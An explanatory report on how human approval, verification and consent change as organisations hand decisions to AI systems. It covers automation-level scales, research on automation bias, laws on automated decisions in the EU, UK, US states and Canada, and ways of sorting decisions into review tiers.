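# Human Approval and Verification in the Move from Manual to AI Decision-Making

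## What human approval does and how it changes with automation

Human approval is the requirement that a person agree to a decision before it takes effect. Organisations relied on it long before they had computers. For example, a supervisor would countersign a large payment, or a head of department would sign off a new hire. When an organisation hands decisions to an AI system, which it can do in stages, it has to decide which of these approvals stay with people.

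A customer writes to a shop to say that a £60 kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. Without automation, a clerk reads the message, looks up the order, looks at the customer's photo, decides the claim is valid and sends the money. The same person proposes, checks and approves the refund, and has no reason to think of these as separate acts.

Now the shop brings in an AI system. A cautious shop starts with a *silent run*, a trial in which the system decides real claims but the shop only records the decisions without using them. After that, the system drafts a decision ("refund £60"), and the shop pays only once the clerk clicks to approve it. This is an *approval step*, a point where an action waits until a person says yes. The clerk is now a *reviewer*, a person who checks the AI system's output before or after it takes effect.

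Some months later the shop lets the system pay claims under £100 by itself. The system then has a *standing permission*, which is agreement given in advance to a defined class of actions. The shop's recorded decision to let it act with less human approval on that class is a *promotion*, and the reverse is a *demotion*. It is hard to decide how much evidence a promotion needs. Larger claims still go to the clerk, as do odd ones, such as a claim with a photograph of a different kettle. Passing a case to a person because it is uncertain, unusual or serious is *escalation*. The clerk may still do *retrospective review* of the small claims, which means checking decisions after they have taken effect. This may cover every payment at first and later only an *audit sample*, which is a set of cases drawn at random for human checking after full review has ended. If the shop automates all claim decisions,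 the system pays or refuses every claim and the clerk watches a screen of daily totals.

### Approval, verification and consent

The clerk working by hand approved and verified the payment at the same time, but automation separates these two tasks. Approval is an act of authority that lets the payment go ahead in the shop's name. Verification is finding out whether the output is right, which here means checking whether the order exists and the kettle in the photograph is cracked. Consent is the agreement of the person whom the decision affects or in whose name someone acts. If the shop would rather give a voucher than cash, for example, the customer consents by agreeing to the voucher.

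A person can approve a decision without verifying it. A clerk can approve forty drafts in a morning without opening a photograph, and every resulting payment is still properly authorised. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are in effect automated because a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This does not prove that they had stopped checking, and an organisation can learn very little from high agreement, since a reviewer who carefully checks a good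 tool will also agree with it most of the time. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Write *p* for the *error rate*, the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong before review, and *d* for the *detection rate*, the share of those wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still get through is then

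p × (1 − d).

If the system drafts 1,000 refund decisions and 4% are wrong, a reviewer who catches three quarters of the 40 errors lets 10 through, while one who catches a quarter lets 30 through. Either way, the shop's log contains a human decision on all 1,000 claims. To measure *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, the shop needs an extra step, such as placing known wrong outputs, called *seeded errors*, in the queue and counting those that reviewers catch. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, tends to lower *d*. So does *approval fatigue*, the decline of attention as a person answers many similar approval requests.

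A person who can check a decision but cannot stop it has verification without approval. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The grades could still have gone out even if its members had found every fault. Similarly, an auditor who discovers in March that the shop should not have paid a refund in January is too late to stop the payment.

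Consent can occur without authorisation or verification. A customer who accepts the voucher has not authorised the shop to issue it and does not know whether anyone looked at the photograph. Authorisation and verification can just as easily occur without consent, as when the clerk checks the claim carefully and approves a voucher but nobody asks the customer. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system is deciding about them, and someone who does not know can neither agree nor object. Adding more reviewers inside the shop does not give that customer a chance to do either.

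### Scales of automation

Engineers described this kind of gradual handover decades before anyone applied it to refunds. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the version that *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces from Sheridan's work, with the refund claim alongside.

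| Level | What the automated system does | The refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does all the work | The clerk handles the claim alone |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows refund, replacement, voucher, refusal |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The screen shows refund or replacement |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen advises a refund; the clerk pays it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | The payment waits for a click |
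| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | The payment leaves after an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The clerk gets a notice of each payment |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The clerk can look a payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects the case for reporting | The clerk sees only the notices the system sends |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The clerk has no part in it |

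The important change for approval comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, every refund needs a clerk's approval, so refunds wait while the clerk is at lunch. At level 6, they go out anyway, because the system treats silence as approval. From level 7 upwards, refunds don't wait for anyone's response, and any checking happens afterwards.

The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, and relates each to a range on the older scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each function to a different degree, which a single scale cannot show.

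Suppose that in the kettle example the clerk still makes the choice, but the system now reads the photographs and reports "damage confirmed". This arrangement is at level 4 or 5 on the ten-level list, with a person in charge. In the four-function model, though, the system has taken over gathering and analysing the evidence, and the clerk is approving a conclusion without having seen that evidence. Approval at the moment of choice can catch earlier errors only if the reviewer has access to the photographs and time to check them.

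### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation has a coarser distinction that is more useful for designing approvals. Under *management by consent*, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under *management by exception*, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot steps in. "Consent" here means the pilot's approval, in the sense used above. The passengers are affected by the descent but have no part in approving it. In the shop, level 5 is management by consent, and management by exception begins at level 6.

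Management by consent is meant to keep people involved and aware of what the machine is about to do by asking for their approval first. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether it does. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried out a sound instruction incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and so approved the proposed action, especially under time pressure. They did worst on the incorrect implementations, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

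The researchers planted a conflict in every descent, so the experiment cannot show how often such lapses happen on an ordinary flight. It does show that trained professionals can approve something they understand without having verified anything. The finding about extra actions applies directly to the shop, where a clerk who expects a refund will check the amount but may well not notice that the system has also closed the customer's account.

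Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports, with an assistant marking the especially good and especially bad departures from the average. Computers later took over the assistant's job. To see how this would work in air traffic control, Dekker and Woods gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents from a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when needed. The controllers found that stepping in early was hard to justify and added to their workload, while stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already going wrong. Using software to flag the exceptions shifted this timing problem to the software's threshold, which was typically reached too early or too late.

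Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the situation is not handling it well. A sudden run of claims for cracked kettles is an anomaly, and it becomes an exception if the AI system pays out on the same photograph forty times. An alarm on the number of claims would detect the run, but not whether the system is handling it well. The air traffic system they studied had not yet been built, which limits how much its details prove, but they cite a real precedent from steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors, unsure whether stepping in would interfere with the automatic correction, often let problems escalate.

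### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Another scale was made for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after what is left for the user to do. They follow one agent and one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five:

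- As *operator*, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
- As *collaborator*, the user shares the plan and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As *consultant*, the user gives preferences and asks for changes while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking the work over directly.
- As *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
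- As *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The fourth role on Feng and colleagues' scale, "approver", can be confused with approval on the Sheridan list. On the Sheridan list, a person who approves every action is at level 5, in the middle. Feng and colleagues place the approver one step from the top of their scale, because that person sees only the few actions that somebody marked in advance or that the agent judged worth raising. A company that reports "human approval" of its agent's work could mean either, and the difference may be thousands of decisions that no person reviewed.

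Their central claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The example agent has the same model and tools at every level, and only the user's role changes. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to drop an approval step, although it may well provide evidence for doing so. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

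The roles are a proposal, illustrated with sketches but not yet tested by experiment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, at the approver level, they do not know how to keep users from rubber-stamping requests or how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to raise. They also observe that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval carries a similar risk to one that needs no approval. This is true whenever the person approving is unable or disinclined to refuse.

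### Bainbridge's argument

A much older paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), explains why a competent person might end up in that state. It discusses chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

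People struggle both to take over from an automated system and to monitor it. The skills needed to take over fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice by the time an emergency happens. To take over, operators also need a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Monitoring is also hard because, as laboratory studies had shown, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

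The last step in Bainbridge's argument, that the monitor has "an impossible task", bears most directly on approval. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is also unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

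An approval step turns the person who used to do the work into a monitor who reviews one case at a time. A refund clerk is prompted to check every claim, unlike an operator watching a dial that rarely moves, but the clerk still has to notice wrong drafts, which become rarer as the system improves. The clerk also learned to recognize false claims by handling claims. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The same concern applies to clerks hired after the change.

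The argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same information as the machine and less time. It is weaker where an output is much easier to check than to produce, or where the reviewer can get information the system did not have, as when a clerk holds a refund until the next day and telephones the customer. Bainbridge suggested ways to keep people involved, including a short period of hands-on work in every shift or practice on a simulator, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She warned against artificially raising the machine's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Anyone who uses seeded errors has to deal with the same problem. She also expected training to cost the most in the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in.

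## What the law says about human decisions, consent and appeal

A person asked to approve decisions can end up clicking through them without checking, and laws differ on whether this counts as human involvement. Before an organisation removes people from a decision, it has to know whether the law requires a person to be involved and what that person must do.

Most of the relevant laws apply only to decisions with serious effects on individuals, such as those about credit, jobs, housing or public benefits. The refund for a cracked kettle is not on Colorado's list of covered decisions. Whether European law covers it is less clear, because £60 is a small sum but the customer may have a legal right to it. A lender's use of AI to decide loan applications is a clearer case, because European, Californian and Colorado rules all cover lending.

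### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, identifies three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal meets the first and third conditions, so Article 22 covers it only if the decision was based solely on automated processing.

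The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A lender therefore cannot escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" on every file, even though a literal reading of the Irish description would allow it.

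Although Article 22 is worded as a right, applicants do not have to invoke it. The law firm Bristows explains in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition in principle. A lender therefore needs one of three exceptions before it can let the system decide alone:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Convenience for the lender is not enough if a less intrusive method would work.
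- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

For consent to be explicit, the applicant must freely agree to this particular use and be able to withdraw that agreement later, so a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. Free agreement is hard to obtain when the applicant has no real alternative, as when an employer asks its own staff to consent. A lender can obtain it much more easily by offering a choice between an instant automated answer and a slower human one.

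A lender that relies on consent or contractual necessity must still, under Article 22(3), let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The lender can remove the approval step, but it must keep someone who can reopen a case afterwards. If the system uses sensitive data, such as health records, the lender needs either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

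These protections do not help applicants who do not know that a machine made the decision, so other articles of the GDPR require the lender to tell applicants that it makes automated decisions of this kind. The lender must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

### Scores that other people rely on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

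Under this argument, the agency would have made no decision and the bank could have said that an employee had made it, which would have left a gap in the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed that gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had described such reliance, saying that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

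Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores almost every time. This fairly describes the consequence but goes slightly beyond what the Court decided. The Court ruled on the agency's score and accepted the German court's description of how banks used it. It did not examine what any bank employee read before refusing a loan.

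A lender that buys scores can no longer assume that Article 22 does not apply because a clerk handles the last step. The same reasoning applies to a lender that produces its own scores and whose staff nearly always follow them. However, the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and it gives no method for distinguishing a clerk who checks a good score before following it from one who never checks.

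### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK version of Article 22. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

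The UK has made a bigger change to what happens when a decision fails that test. The IPKat's *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* describes the old article as a near-total ban. Now a UK organisation can generally make significant decisions by machine if it provides safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Official guidance for businesses on the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says organisations must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and challenge it, and provide human intervention. If a clerk clicks through loan refusals without reading them, a lender in Leeds must notify applicants and let them appeal, whereas a lender in Munich needs one of the three exceptions before it can refuse anyone this way.

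The Act does not fully define "meaningful". It requires the organisation to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations that decide what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act 2018, give ministers the same power.

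The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is still developing its view. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's local councils, has published its own advice, *Humans in the lead* (2026), with the law firm Shoosmiths. LOTI advises that a token check is not enough, and that someone competent must do the review in good time. It also warns councils that many decisions outside the rules on solely automated decisions still carry duties of human review and transparency under other law. A council that passes the "meaningful involvement" test therefore still needs to check its duties under those other laws.

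### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the way an organisation uses it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, credit and access to public services. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

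- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

This list does not require a person to approve every decision. A lender could let a high-risk system decide loans while trained staff monitor it and intervene, if the arrangement also complies with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 places more demands on the system's design than on any single decision, since even a careful reviewer cannot exercise oversight if the screen offers no way to reverse the output.

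The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. An organisation cannot act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and allows the two checks to be recorded in automatic logs. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can depart from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule also does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

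These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and essential services. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so lenders get no extra time to comply with it.

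### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s rules on automated decision-making technology received final approval on 22 September 2025, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

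The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who understands how to read and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the case, and has the authority to decide differently based on that analysis. All three are required, so a business fails the test if its reviewer has expertise and full authority but never opens the file, or studies the file carefully but has to follow the score.

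A business that fails the test must notify people before it uses the technology, including telling them how the system works and what happens if they decline it. It must then either let people opt out into another process or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include one for some tools that only assess whether a candidate can do a job or course. Smaller businesses may not be covered at all, because the underlying privacy law has thresholds for revenue and for the amount of personal data a business handles or sells.

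### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

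The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes that decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance as a score or recommendation. A lender with careful human reviewers can therefore still fall under the law. A covered lender must tell people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the system's role in it.

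The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have the decision reviewed, but the lender has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines a meaningful reviewer as someone who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, has training, considers the relevant primary evidence and understands the main factors behind the output. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", which rules out behavior almost identical to automation bias.

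The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the reviewer, where feasible, to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. It would bar the reviewer from using any automated decision tool and require the company to answer within 45 days and keep timestamps and a written justification. These details are still proposals, and a revised draft followed on 6 October, so companies can't yet safely design a process around them.

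Two of the draft's examples show that the right kind of review depends on the complaint. In one, a landlord's system recommends against renewing a lease because of recorded violations, but the tenant has evidence that investigations cleared them. Running the system again would not help because it lacks that evidence, so a person has to read the evidence. In the other, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off.

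The law has large gaps. It mostly exempts insurers already covered by Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms, as well as many health organisations, though not their employment decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people cannot sue companies that violate their rights.

### Denied health claims and Canada's impact levels

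Some US states go further for health insurance by reserving certain refusals for a qualified person. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review a denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. In 2025 Texas passed a law barring companies that review claims from using an automated system to wholly or partly make an adverse determination.

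These laws restrict automated refusals of care but give insurers much more freedom to automate approvals, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. States can also relax professional rules for a pilot program, as Utah did when it waived parts of its prescribing law.

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when their impact is larger. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, binds federal departments but not private companies. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. At level I the effects on people are small, brief and reversible, and at level IV they are very large and irreversible. Systems at levels I and II can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must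 take part at defined points, and a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give people a way to challenge the outcome.

The Directive is the clearest of these texts about when a person must be involved, but it is less precise about what that person must do. If a department only has to record a person's name, it can easily show that a human made the final decision.

### An officer who signs 200 recommendations an hour

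Suppose a lender's officer signs 200 AI recommendations an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The officer may reject any of them, and the screen shows a score, a recommended decision and a link to the applicant's file. The officer is instead an insurer's physician in the health-law version of this example and a federal official in the Canadian version.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does the signature count as human involvement? |
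|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Probably not, as the officer cannot consider all the relevant data |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | Probably not, but the lender can still decide by machine if it provides the safeguards |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems | It does not settle the matter; the test is whether staff can oversee the system effectively |
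| California's technology rules | Compliance due 1 January 2027 | No, unless the officer really analyses the output and other relevant information |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | It does not remove the lender's duties, and it would fail as a review on appeal |
| California and Arizona health-claim laws | In force | Doubtful, even for a physician, if nobody weighs the individual patient's case |
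| Canada's Directive, levels III and IV | In force for federal departments | Possibly, since a person formally makes the final decision |

The entries are judgements about how each text would apply, because none of these laws sets a minimum review time. Speed is strong evidence of inadequate review when the file contains bank statements and a letter from the applicant. It is weaker evidence when the officer only has to confirm that a score is below a fixed cut-off, as in Colorado's store-card example. To defend the 200 signatures, a lender would need records of which files the officer opened, what the officer had authority to change, and how often and why the officer disagreed.

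Canada is the most doubtful entry. The wording seems to accept a merely formal decision, but courts there can set aside a decision if the official blindly followed a rule instead of exercising the discretion the law gave them. Decisions by an official who signed everything unread would be vulnerable to that challenge.

If the 200 recommendations were facial-recognition matches, one officer's signature would not be enough under the AI Act once the duties apply, however long the officer spent on each match. A second person would have to check the matches separately, unless an exception for public authorities applied.

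Even California's law, which does not accept a signature alone as human involvement, does not require the lender to know its reviewers' detection rate, *d*. Its three-part test covers what the officer knows, does and has authority to do, so an officer who spends five minutes on each file and still misses most of the errors could pass.

### How strict the rules should be

The case for strict rules rests on protecting the person refused. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects Article 22 to human dignity and to protection from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Strict rules also have a practical purpose, because applicants often have information the system lacks, like the tenant whose violations turned out to be unfounded, and they need a person with the power to act on it.

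Strict definitions of human involvement also stop organisations from using token review to avoid their duties. In California, a business that passes the involvement test doesn't have to provide the notices, opt-outs or appeals required by the state's rules on automated decision-making technology. If one click were enough to pass, businesses would have a reason to hire someone just to click. In October 2026, EPIC and two other consumer groups urged Colorado to strengthen its draft rules.

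Business groups argued the other side at the same hearing. Colorado's October draft would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who works through the evidence and reaches the same answer as the system would trigger the presumption, so the company would have less reason to pay for the review.

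The point about incentives is good. The complaint that the rule "penalizes accuracy" is less convincing, because a company could rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer had independently examined substantial information. A lender with real reviewers should have that evidence, while the officer with 18 seconds per file would struggle to produce it. Keeping the evidence costs money, though, and Crenshaw notes that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

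The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more basic objection. He argues that oversight rules rely on people to do checks they cannot reliably do. If he is right, a stricter definition of involvement mainly slows decisions and improves documentation. Like Bainbridge's argument, this objection is much weaker against an appeal, where the person affected can bring new evidence.

Appeals can correct only the decisions that people challenge. If a lender wrongly refuses 40 applicants and one in ten appeals, even a perfect reviewer corrects only four of the refusals. Appeals also don't correct wrongly approved loans, because borrowers don't challenge them. The share of refused applicants who appeal depends partly on what the lender tells them. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with Colorado in October 2026, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need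 to identify the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it. An applicant told only that they "did not meet our criteria" cannot know that the lender used someone else's payment record.

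## Choosing which decisions keep an approval step

Laws on human involvement cover only some decisions. A lender may have to keep a person involved when it refuses loans, but no statute covers whether a shop clerk should approve a £60 refund or an engineer should approve an edit to a help page. Organisations have to make most of these choices themselves, and they can't require approval for everything because reviewers don't have time to check every decision.

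An organisation can sort its decisions into classes and assign each class approval beforehand, review afterwards or no routine review. It then checks whether each review is worth the resources it takes and whether its reviewers can handle all the cases.

### Sorting decisions into classes

It is better to sort actions than whole systems. A single refund system may track parcels, pay claims, refuse claims and close accounts, and an error in each has different consequences. For every action, the organisation answers five questions:

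- Severity: how much harm does a typical error do, and how much could the worst one do?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the action, how fast and at what cost?
- Frequency: how many of these decisions come up in a day?
- Uncertainty: how often is the system wrong, and how well does the organisation know that rate?
- Who bears the loss: does an error hurt the organisation, or someone who had no say in using the system?

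If the answers vary a lot within a class, the class is too broad. The shop might split refunds at £100 for this reason. Its finished list could look like this, with invented volumes:

| Action | Severity | Reversible? | Per day | Uncertainty | Who loses | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where a parcel is | Very low | Yes | 2,000 | Low | Customer, slightly | No routine review |
| Pay a refund under £100 | Low | Rarely | 300 | Low | Shop | Retrospective review |
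| Refuse a refund | Moderate | Yes, if the customer complains | 40 | Moderate | Customer | Approval beforehand |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | High | Partly | 2 | High | Customer | Approval beforehand |

Decisions that could cause serious, irreversible harm need approval beforehand, while those where any error would be trivial and easy for anyone to correct need only a log entry. For decisions in between, retrospective review is enough if a reviewer can find and correct an error before it does much damage. Reviewing the small refunds afterwards also makes sense, even though the shop will rarely get its money back, because each loss is small and the clerk can stop the system from repeating a mistake.

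The refusals show why it matters who bears the loss. In principle, a refusal is easier to reverse than a payment, but the shop will reverse it only if the customer complains, and many won't. An organisation notices its own losses in its accounts but may never hear about a customer's.

If nobody knows how often the system is wrong on a class of decisions, that class should start with an approval step and keep it until there is evidence that the system is reliable enough without it.

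### Singapore's framework and two companies that use tiers

Singapore's government has published detailed guidance on this kind of sorting. The digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced it on 22 January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026). The framework is advice to organisations and, unlike the laws on lending or health claims, is not legally binding.

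The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error is acceptable in the field, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse what it does. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it put on the wrong day but can't unsend an email to a customer. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own work, the complexity of the task, and its exposure to untrusted material such as web pages.

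IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour catches cases that a list of action types would miss, because choosing a route is normally harmless. IMDA also advises denying an action by default if no approver is reachable or no approval policy covers it. Without that rule, any action the organisation forgot to list would go ahead unreviewed.

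The framework's risk factors do not include who bears the loss, so an organisation that follows them has to add that factor. The framework also sets no thresholds, unlike Canada's impact levels, which each require a specific degree of human involvement. The framework's examples of irreversible actions include payments, so a shop that followed it literally would have a clerk approve every £5 refund.

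One of the framework's case studies has a complete set of tiers. Dayos, a company that automates business software, built an agent to handle its own IT requests. Staff scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, are in Tier 1. The agent proposes a fix, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a selection every biweekly cycle.
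- About 30%, including failed connections between systems, are in Tier 2. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off before it acts.
- About 10%, including security changes and releases of software to live systems, are in Tier 3. The agent does not touch these.

Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, which seems right for a password reset but less convincing for access requests. The company can revoke access it should not have granted, but the employee will still know what they read before the audit. The employee's confirmation is also a weak check, because the employee is the one who wanted the access. Splitting access requests by data sensitivity would fix both problems.

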